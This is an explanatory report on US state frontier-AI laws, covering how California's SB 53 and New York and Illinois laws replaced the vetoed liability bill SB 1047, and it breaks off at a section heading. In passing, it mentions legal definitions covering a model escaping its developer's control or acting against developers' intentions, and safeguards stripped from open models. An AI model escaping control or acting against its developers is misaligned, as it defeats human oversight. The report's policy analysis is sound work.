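# Transparency-first frontier AI laws in the United States: why they passed after liability bills failed, and whether they lead to stronger rules

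## What is a transparency-first AI bill, and what was the alternative?

A transparency-first AI bill mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not set a level of safety that an AI model must meet. California, New York and Illinois enacted such laws between September 2025 and July 2026, aimed at the few companies that build the most powerful models. The laws deal with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than everyday disputes over things like biased hiring software or copied artwork.

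The main alternative was liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for failing to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, a briefing from the United States Studies Centre, a research center in Sydney. These labels simplify the bills slightly, since SB 1047 also required disclosures and SB 53 also allows fines. But a company gets into trouble under a liability law for carelessly causing harm, and under SB 53 for misleading the public, failing to report an incident or breaking its own published rules.

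### Which models and companies the laws cover

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and which can each do many tasks, such as drafting a contract, debugging a program or summarizing a chemistry paper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), a study that Newsom requested at the time of the veto, uses "frontier models" for the most capable foundation models. Nobody can say exactly where "most capable" begins, so lawmakers define the term by the amount of computation used in training. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA).

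An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The figure is a total, although official and think-tank documents sometimes describe it as a rate per second. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, equates 10^27 operations with a standard laptop running for 30 million years, so the legal threshold of 10^26 would take the laptop about three million years. AI companies use specialized chips instead. By the figures in *GATE* (2025), a paper on the economics of AI automation, one Nvidia H100, the leading training chip of the time, can perform about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. Reaching 10^26 in a year would take about 3,300 of them running at full capacity.

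Real training runs waste some of that capacity. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a chip delivers 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 40 percent of its peak at low numerical precision. The run then needs about 35 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, added 50 percent for bugs and failed attempts, for a total of $104 million. That covers only computing, at 2024 prices.

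The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which imposed duties on training runs above that size from October 2023 until January 2025 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). State legislators kept the threshold after the order lapsed. The European Union sets its own at 10^25, a tenth as high.

Outsiders have trouble telling which models exceed the threshold because companies often do not publish their compute figures. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first to exceed it. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* stated, after SB 53 became law, that no existing model had reached it. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also differ. Epoch AI puts it at roughly 6 × 10^25, with low precision,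 while *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the think tank CSIS, counts it above 10^26. The law can still bind companies because they know their own totals, but a journalist or a rival cannot easily check which companies should be complying.

The threshold will also cover more models as computing gets cheaper. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year but leaves the decision to the legislature.

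SB 53 also sets a second threshold, based on revenue. It defines a large frontier developer as a company that trains frontier models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply only to these companies. According to the statute's findings, the purpose is to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

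SB 53 also sets a threshold for harm. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives one person fatal medical advice falls outside this definition, regardless of its developer's conduct.

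### The legal tools

Legislators who want to reduce risks of this size have several instruments, and a single law can combine them.

| Tool | What the company must do | Example | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish how it assesses and reduces risk | SB 53 requires large frontier developers to post a frontier AI framework, the document that sets this out. | The state attorney general, by suing for a penalty |
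| Incident reporting | Tell the government when something goes badly wrong | SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. | The state attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | Let employees report dangers without punishment | A safety researcher who warns the attorney general of a catastrophic danger can sue an employer that retaliates. | The employee, in court |
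| Third-party audit | Let an independent body check whether it follows its framework and the law | Illinois will require an outside audit of large developers every year. | The state attorney general |
| Duty of care backed by liability | Take reasonable care to prevent harm, and pay if carelessness causes it | A carmaker that carelessly sells cars with faulty brakes pays the people hurt in the crashes. | A court, after injured people or the state sue |
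| Approval before release | Satisfy a regulator that the product is safe before selling it | A drug company needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval to market a new medicine. | The agency that grants approval |

SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company doesn't follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about its risks. But the company chooses what the framework contains, so it can comply by following one that commits it to very little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

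Much therefore depends on who reads the documents and what they do next. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publication lets researchers, journalists and officials hold companies to account, and that it is a small burden because companies already produce most of the information for their own use. They also discuss "transparency washing", in which a company publishes a lot but changes nothing. To prevent this, they propose clear standards and a plan for acting on the published information, though a disclosure law does not automatically provide either.

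Incident reports cover what a framework failed to anticipate. The usual model is aviation, where investigators collect reports of accidents and near misses so the whole industry can learn from them. But a report depends on somebody noticing the problem and being willing to admit it. Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance in reporting adverse reactions to vaccines, even where reporting is mandatory. Whistleblower protection partly addresses this by giving the state a source inside the company that management does not control. An audit costs more, but it gives the state another source without relying on an employee to risk a career.

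Under a liability approach, the state does not have to specify safety practices in advance. If harm occurs, a court decides whether the developer took the care that a reasonable developer would have taken, and whether any lapse caused the harm. The prospect of a lawsuit is supposed to make companies careful beforehand, including about dangers that no regulator has thought of. But a developer cannot know today what a judge will find reasonable in five years, and a company worth less than the damage it causes cannot pay for all of it. Compensation is also a poor substitute for preventing a catastrophe that kills thousands. SB 53 adds its duties to existing law, so people injured by a model can still sue under the ordinary rules on negligence, but California declined to create a new liability regime specifically for frontier AI.

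Approval before release is the most demanding tool because the company has to wait for permission. None of the three state laws includes it, but it isn't a fringe idea. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The Trump administration, otherwise hostile to AI regulation, considered a government review before release in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. The resulting order, issued in June, made participation voluntary.

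### The veto and the fallback bill

A sponsor who cannot pass a preferred bill can instead seek the strongest version acceptable to the last person who can block it, usually the governor. California's governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot rewrite it. In both California and New York, two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but this hardly ever happens. California's legislature last did so around 1980.

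In a toy example of the bargaining, an AI law's strictness runs from 0, meaning no law, to 10. The sponsor wants a 10 and the governor wants a 3. If the governor judges laws only by their distance from 3, a 6 is as bad as no law, since both are three points away. The governor will therefore sign anything up to 6 and veto anything stricter. The sponsor's best move is to send a 6, because a 9 would be vetoed and leave the state with no law.

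The sponsor has to guess how strong a bill the governor will accept. A veto gives the sponsor some information, especially if the governor explains the objections, but it sets the bill back. Talks with the governor's staff before the final vote can provide that information without the setback. The governor may also become willing to accept a stronger bill if the companies that lobbied against the first one drop their opposition or if events make inaction look worse.

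New York's governor can also agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, to change it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide from an open-government advocacy group, explains that the negotiations are private and that most amendments pass between January and March. The original bill remains the law until the governor signs the amendment, so a governor who signs first has to trust the legislature to pass it. Many of these changes are modest. In 2022, for example, the governor agreed to sign a bill on the review of state contracts if legislators raised the review threshold from $85,000 to $125,000.

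In the toy example, the chapter amendment lets the governor make the last offer. If the bill is at 9, the governor can offer to sign it if the legislature will amend it to 3, and a legislature that prefers 3 to nothing will agree. The veto threat is weaker against a bill at 5, because this governor would rather sign it than have no law. Sarji argues in *Chapter Amendment vs Veto in New York* that governors have a reason to prefer this route even when they could veto the bill, because the legislature may override a veto or pass the same text again, and the governor then loses the chance to shape the details.

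Even after a governor signs an AI bill, federal law may preempt it, meaning displace it. State law can preempt local law in the same way, and SB 53 bars cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Federal preemption is the larger threat. According to CSIS, Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace those laws with a light national framework. An executive order alone cannot strike down a state statute, but it can make the statute more expensive to defend.

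### The bills in order

- **SB 1047, California.** Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.
- **SB 53, California.** Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and Newsom signed it on September 29. It took effect in January 2026.
- **The RAISE Act, New York.** The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, subject to a chapter amendment that became law in March 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, judge that the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".
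- **SB 315, Illinois.** The state House approved it unanimously in late May 2026, as Varona (2026), in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, reported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It takes effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028.

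The removal of liability is the obvious explanation for why these laws passed after SB 1047 failed, but SB 53 also differed from SB 1047 in other ways, and the companies had their own reasons to want a settled rule. A second question is whether the laws will lead to stronger ones. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, called SB 53 a small step that gives policymakers a foundation to build on. On that view, legislators will learn what to require next from the reports and incidents that are disclosed. The rival prediction is that legislation will stop at disclosure, because companies that already comply with one law and politicians who have already signed one can say that the problem has been dealt with.

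## Why did California's SB 1047 fail?

SB 1047 failed because Governor Newsom vetoed it a month after the legislature passed it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut their models down. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

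### What the bill required

The bill applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. At the 2024 prices that Clark used, a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs $69 million, so the dollar threshold was harder to meet. A company could also become a developer by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million to fine-tune someone else's covered model (train it further on new data). A state agency could have changed the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

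The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which were similar to the catastrophic risks that SB 53 later defined. But it set the damage threshold for cyberattacks and crimes at $500 million, half of SB 53's, and counted only cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, and a final clause added other harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before starting to train a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, including harms that might arise after someone modified the model. Developers could choose their own tests, but the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether they had followed it. They also had to publish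 the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer did not need a regulator's permission, but the bill still set a legal limit on what a company could put on the market, which SB 53 does not do.

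SB 1047 would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2026 and to publish a redacted copy of the audit. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required large data centers to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's thresholds, audit rules and guidance.

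### How liability would have worked

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking its safety duties. People injured by a model would have had to rely on ordinary negligence law, which the bill left in place.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack on a power grid, and the attack does $600 million in damage. To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to prove that the developer broke one of its duties, probably the duty of reasonable care, and that this caused the damage. The court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk, but none of these factors would be conclusive. The developer would have a strong defense if it had tested for this danger and installed safeguards as good as its competitors',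 but not if it had skipped its own tests. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

SB 1047's penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that is up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The attorney general could also seek damages for the harm, so the $600 million attack might have cost the developer far more than the penalty. In the worst cases, a court could add punitive damages. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to their customers, and courts could hold a company liable even if it had set up subsidiaries to avoid liability.

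These penalties applied only if a violation hurt someone, caused property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that the attorney general could not sue before one of these conditions was met. But the bill put no such condition on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) read the bill as allowing injunctions before any harm occurred, and worried that the state might overreach. Injunctions would have been hard to win, since California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

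### What critics got wrong

Some opponents described a much harsher bill than the one the legislature passed. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Earlier drafts required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. A developer who made an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have committed perjury, even if a user then used the model in a crime.

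Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made a better version of this objection. It argued that risk assessments involve many judgment calls, so executives might fear prosecution for leaving out a danger, and their lawyers would advise them to list every danger imaginable. The August 2024 amendments removed the perjury clause, and the final bill created no new criminal liability.

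Critics also claimed that developers would have to prove that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe, but the drafts they were criticizing required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Even after the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared the bill to making engine designers automatically liable for any dangerous vehicle someone later built with their engine. That would be strict liability, under which a company is liable however careful it was, whereas the amended bill required only reasonable care.

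The shutdown requirement, often called a kill switch, alarmed supporters of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would kill open-source AI, since developers cannot control a model they have released. Brookings found the wording at the time ambiguous. The final bill required a shutdown capability only for models and copies the developer controlled.

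### The August amendments and the votes

The Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill with major amendments on August 15, 2024. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The main changes were:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | Available even if no harm occurred | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
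| Safety standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Civil liability under existing law |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with the new board overseeing its work |
| Safety protocols and audits | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions |
| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations |
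| Fine-tuning someone else's model | No permanent minimum cost | No duties below $10 million |

The bill gained publication rules and stricter audit rules, but the state lost much of its power to act before harm occurred. Brookings judged that the change to civil penalties significantly reduced the bill's protection, because the state could no longer fine a company for dangerous carelessness that had not yet led to harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic, which had asked for this change, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain.

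The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. More senators opposed the final bill than the original, although the amendments had weakened it. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, six more than the bill received.

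### The arguments over start-ups, open models and science

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill with two other advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Its best-known supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers. Its opponents included OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and several of California's Democratic members of Congress, including former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern.

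OpenAI (2024) mainly argued that the federal government should regulate risks to national security, and that different rules in every state would slow American companies down. It did not discuss liability in its letter, but other opponents did, including the Chamber of Commerce, which called the bill's liability risks "untenable".

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would soon cover small companies. It compared the bill's computing threshold to the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. It also pointed out that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) replied in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that only the very largest start-ups could afford a $100 million training run.

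The supporters had the stronger argument. A start-up can raise $100 million without spending it all on training one model, and because the bill set a minimum training cost, cheaper computing would not by itself have brought small developers under it. But the Chamber of Commerce made a better point about start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Although the bill would have placed no duties on these start-ups, they could have lost access to a model if its developer decided not to release it for fear of liability.

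**Open models.** A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users. It can do neither once it publishes the model for anyone to download, and someone else can then train the model on weapons data that the developer had carefully left out. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, warned that the bill would push developers to keep their models closed, making it harder for researchers to study them and for small firms to compete. They also doubted that the bill would stop criminals, who could download an equivalent model released in another state.

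Calvin answered that a developer would be responsible only if its model had materially helped the criminal. Developers of open models still had reason to worry. Brookings noted that people had stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was unreasonable. Ordinary negligence law might lead to the same result, in which case the bill would have changed less than either side thought. But the bill would have given the attorney general a clear way to bring the case, and a cautious company would have taken that into account.

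**Scientific uncertainty.** Lofgren and Eshoo argued that nobody yet had reliable tests for the dangers the bill described, so the state lacked the evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They preferred to target harms that were already happening, such as scams and fake pornography, and to control the physical materials needed for weapons. Bengio and colleagues accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought them likely enough to justify safety testing. They added that if the dangers were science fiction, companies should not object to being accountable for preventing them.

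That last argument overlooks that a company can spend years paying for precautions and legal advice over a danger that never materializes. Anthropic had a more convincing answer. It agreed that the science was too young for detailed rules, and argued that the state should therefore let companies choose their methods while giving them a strong reason to choose well. It expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years, too soon to wait for settled standards. The drawback of this approach is legal uncertainty, which the Chamber of Commerce complained about.

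### What Newsom's veto message said

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) gave four overlapping reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. It could therefore give the public a "false sense of security".
- It ignored how people used a model. A large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.
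- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.
- It might hold back useful innovation, and it might not adapt as the technology changed.

Newsom did not give liability as a reason for the veto, and he did not mention lawsuits, damages, penalties, open models or audits. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that the state had no role in regulating national security risks. At the time of the veto, he asked a group of experts for advice on what to do next.

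Newsom came closest to addressing liability in a sentence calling for clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors". "Bad actors" could mean careless developers, but the Chamber of Commerce had used the same phrase for people who misuse a model, and had complained that SB 1047 punished developers instead of them. If Newsom meant it that way, he may have shared the objection to developer liability without saying so. One ambiguous phrase is weak evidence for this, though a governor might well prefer not to argue in public that AI companies shouldn't have to pay for a catastrophe.

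Some of Newsom's stated reasons are hard to take at face value. His complaint about large models implies that the bill should have covered more developers, while his complaint about basic tasks implies that its requirements should have been lighter. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener said that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. Newsom's point about how people use a model also fits biased hiring software better than biological weapons, since an ordinary chatbot could give someone at home dangerous instructions. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of where a model is used.

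### Did industry pressure kill the bill?

Many observers linked the veto to the technology industry. The Los Angeles Times mentioned the industry's opposition in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Gluck wrote in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) that the decision came amid "staunch resistance" from the industry. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, went further and blamed the "enduring power and influence" of wealthy technology companies.

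Newsom's reasons resemble those of the bill's opponents. A month earlier, the Chamber of Commerce had told legislators that the bill confused size with risk and would leave cheaper dangerous models unchecked. It had also pointed out how many of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, as Newsom did near the start of his message. Lofgren and Eshoo had also raised the lack of evidence before he did. Newsom may have heard these arguments from opponents or reached similar conclusions himself, and the resemblance does not show whether he found them persuasive or merely useful. He was not simply refusing to regulate the industry, since he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days.

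Wiener said he would have welcomed Newsom's objections while there was still time to change the bill. This suggests he made his August concessions without knowing which ones would matter to Newsom. The amendments met several of Anthropic's demands, but Newsom objected mainly to the criteria for which models the bill covered, and the amendments had kept that approach.

### Was it really a liability bill?

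SB 1047 is more accurately described as a duty-of-care bill, with liability as the main way of enforcing the duty. Wiener later called it a liability law, which is fair as a contrast with SB 53 but leaves out most of the bill. Testing, publication, audits and incident reports took up far more of the text than the attorney general's power to sue. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a direct safety rule, which a court could have enforced with an injunction before anyone was hurt.

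The two sides also disagreed about how much of the liability was new. In 2024, opponents stressed that the bill created new civil liability. Andreessen Horowitz made this point in reply to a letter in which Wiener had played it down. The firm argued that software companies usually face little liability for negligence, because their contracts with users prevent many claims over purely financial losses. Brookings argued instead that AI developers already owed reasonable care under existing law and that the bill largely clarified what this meant.

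Both were partly right. Reasonable care is an old legal standard, and the bill would not have given injured people a new right to sue. But the bill would have spelled out what the standard required of AI developers and let the attorney general enforce it with penalties that grew with the cost of the model. Anthropic, which supported this part of the bill, thought that tying liability to the quality of a company's safety protocol would encourage companies to write protocols that worked. Without that kind of incentive, it warned, a company could publish a very weak plan and risk only public disapproval.

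## How did disclosure become the compromise?

The fight over SB 1047 centered on liability, the shutdown requirement and the computing threshold. The bill's rules on publication and whistleblowers drew much less criticism, and the next attempt built on them. Between the veto in September 2024 and July 2025, a critic of the bill, a researcher who feared an AI catastrophe, a leading AI company and Newsom's experts all recommended that developers disclose more. Their reasons differed, and some doubted that disclosure would be enough.

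### The first proposals

Two weeks after the veto, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, had criticized SB 1047. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who ran a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, was far more worried about the risks. They still disagreed about the bill, but both were deeply uncertain about how capable AI would become, and both thought outsiders knew too little about what companies were building. They argued that a poorly informed public might pass bad laws or fail to act when it needed to.

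They proposed four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments:

- A company would announce when it first observed a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it got there, and a federal agency could make the announcement without naming the company.
- It would publish the goals and principles that it trained its models to follow, so that users could tell intended behavior from mistakes.
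- It would publish its safety case, meaning its argument that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve the argument.
- Its employees would get whistleblower protections based on those in SB 1047, which both authors thought were reasonably close to ideal.

None of these disclosure measures would let the government stop a release. Ball and Kokotajlo expected transparency to win wider support than other rules because it had less potential to do harm. They could agree on it without changing their minds about the danger, since people can see disclosure as protection against a law passed in a panic if they expect modest progress, or as an early warning if they expect a catastrophe.

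Anthropic at first wanted more than disclosure. *The case for targeted regulation*, which it published the same autumn, asked governments to make companies publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to check them. But the paper repeated Anthropic's earlier warning that companies could publish very weak plans, and argued that regulation should therefore also push companies towards policies that worked. For example, regulators might list the dangers that a policy must address or set standards that it must meet. Anthropic urged governments to act within 18 months.

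The following July, Anthropic asked for less. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a framework for managing risks from weapons of mass destruction and from models acting against their developers' intentions. Developers would also certify that they were following the framework and publish a summary of their safety tests with each new model. Anthropic suggested applying the rules only to companies above a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

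Anthropic also wanted to make it illegal for a company to lie about following its framework. This would help whistleblowers, because many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, and a company that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

Anthropic's 2025 proposal listed the dangers that a framework had to cover but did not require the safeguards to be good enough. The company now argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods became outdated within months. It said that disclosure would give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further, and that a law would stop companies from withdrawing what they already published voluntarily. Neither this proposal nor Ball and Kokotajlo's included incident reports or outside audits, but Newsom's experts recommended incident reporting and outside checks.

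### The California report's argument

The experts published their final report on June 17, 2025. Fei-Fei Li, one of their three leaders, had opposed SB 1047. The report, written by Bommasani and colleagues, endorsed no bill but gave legislators a detailed argument for starting with disclosure.

Bommasani and colleagues began with the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for proof, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave it no time to respond. They rejected the idea that only past harm counts as evidence, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. This partly answers Lofgren and Eshoo, who had complained that the state lacked the evidence to justify SB 1047. But predictions about nuclear weapons rest on well-tested physics,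 and Bommasani and colleagues described the science of AI testing as immature.

Developers know the most about their own models, but they shared little of that knowledge. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. On average, they scored 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15 percent for disclosing how people were using their models. Some of the report's most worrying evidence came from the companies themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic said it had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. No law required either company to publish these findings.

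Bommasani and colleagues then discussed industries that had hidden what they knew. Tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while paying to dispute the harm in public. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Some commenters on a draft objected that AI companies had been much more open, and the authors agreed that the motives might differ. The comparison is still useful because even an honest company with a product to sell has a reason to read ambiguous test results in its own favor.

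They concluded that early policy should produce evidence, through disclosure, incident reports and outside testing, so that officials could see whether companies' existing practices were adequate or stronger rules were needed. They also wanted the state to act soon, because early choices are hard to reverse. For example, the internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and the security gaps they left became very expensive to fix.

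This is a good argument for disclosure as a first step, but Bommasani and colleagues did not specify which findings should lead to stricter rules. A legislator could accept all of their reasoning, pass a disclosure law and then wait indefinitely for better evidence.

### What "trust but verify" meant

The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It said governments should rely on developers' expertise, because developers understand the technology best, but someone independent should check their claims. When Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill put this principle into effect through disclosure requirements. Disclosure covers only part of that principle, since the report repeatedly described transparency as insufficient without verification.

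AI developers or contractors they paid were doing much of the risk testing. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party assessment "essential" because outsiders are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and do not depend on the developer for money. But many companies could ban researchers who exposed flaws under their terms of service. Bommasani and colleagues therefore discussed a safe harbor, which would legally protect safety research in the public interest. More than 350 researchers and advocates had requested one in 2024.

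Most of this discussion was about outsiders testing models, which is different from auditing whether a company follows its own rules. The authors spoke favorably of third-party auditing but did not propose requiring yearly audits. Commenters on the draft pointed out that AI evaluation was a young field with no agreed standards and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models.

The authors recommended requiring developers to report incidents, letting users report them voluntarily, and sharing the reports with agencies that already had authority over the danger involved. The state would also need staff to read the reports. For comparison, the federal cybersecurity agency expected its own mandatory reporting system to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

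They advised starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, so that serious cases would not get lost among trivial ones, and widening it later. This conflicts somewhat with their aim of discovering dangers that nobody had anticipated, because a company following a short list has no duty to report a new kind of failure that isn't on it. The plan depends on an agency reviewing the reports and having the authority to change the list.

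### How little the report said about liability

Bommasani and colleagues mentioned liability only in passing. They treated lawsuits mainly as an expensive result of secrecy and suggested that companies with sound, independently verified practices could reduce their legal exposure. They did not examine whether a developer should pay for a catastrophe or whether SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have made companies more careful.

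The report's own tobacco example suggests that liability deserved consideration as a source of evidence, because lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to reveal what they knew. That happened only after decades of preventable deaths, which is a strong reason not to rely on liability alone. But it is not a reason to choose disclosure instead of liability, and the report did not claim that it was. It described gathering evidence as complementary to other policies, such as encouraging insurance. Still, a legislator could leave liability out of a bill and accurately say that the bill followed the experts' advice.

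### The vote on a federal moratorium

While the experts were finishing their report, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was promoting as part of President Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that two White House technology advisers supported it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reported that the opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

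Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal then collapsed, and Blackburn proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against, according to the U.S. Senate (2025) floor log.

The 99-1 margin exaggerates support for state laws on frontier AI. All 100 senators voted, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision. Blackburn's concerns included children's online safety and privacy, while the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quoted Senator Maria Cantwell on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans also worried their states would lose federal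 internet grants. These concerns had little to do with catastrophic risk. But the vote removed the immediate danger that California would spend months negotiating a law that Congress had already blocked.

### How Wiener expanded SB 53

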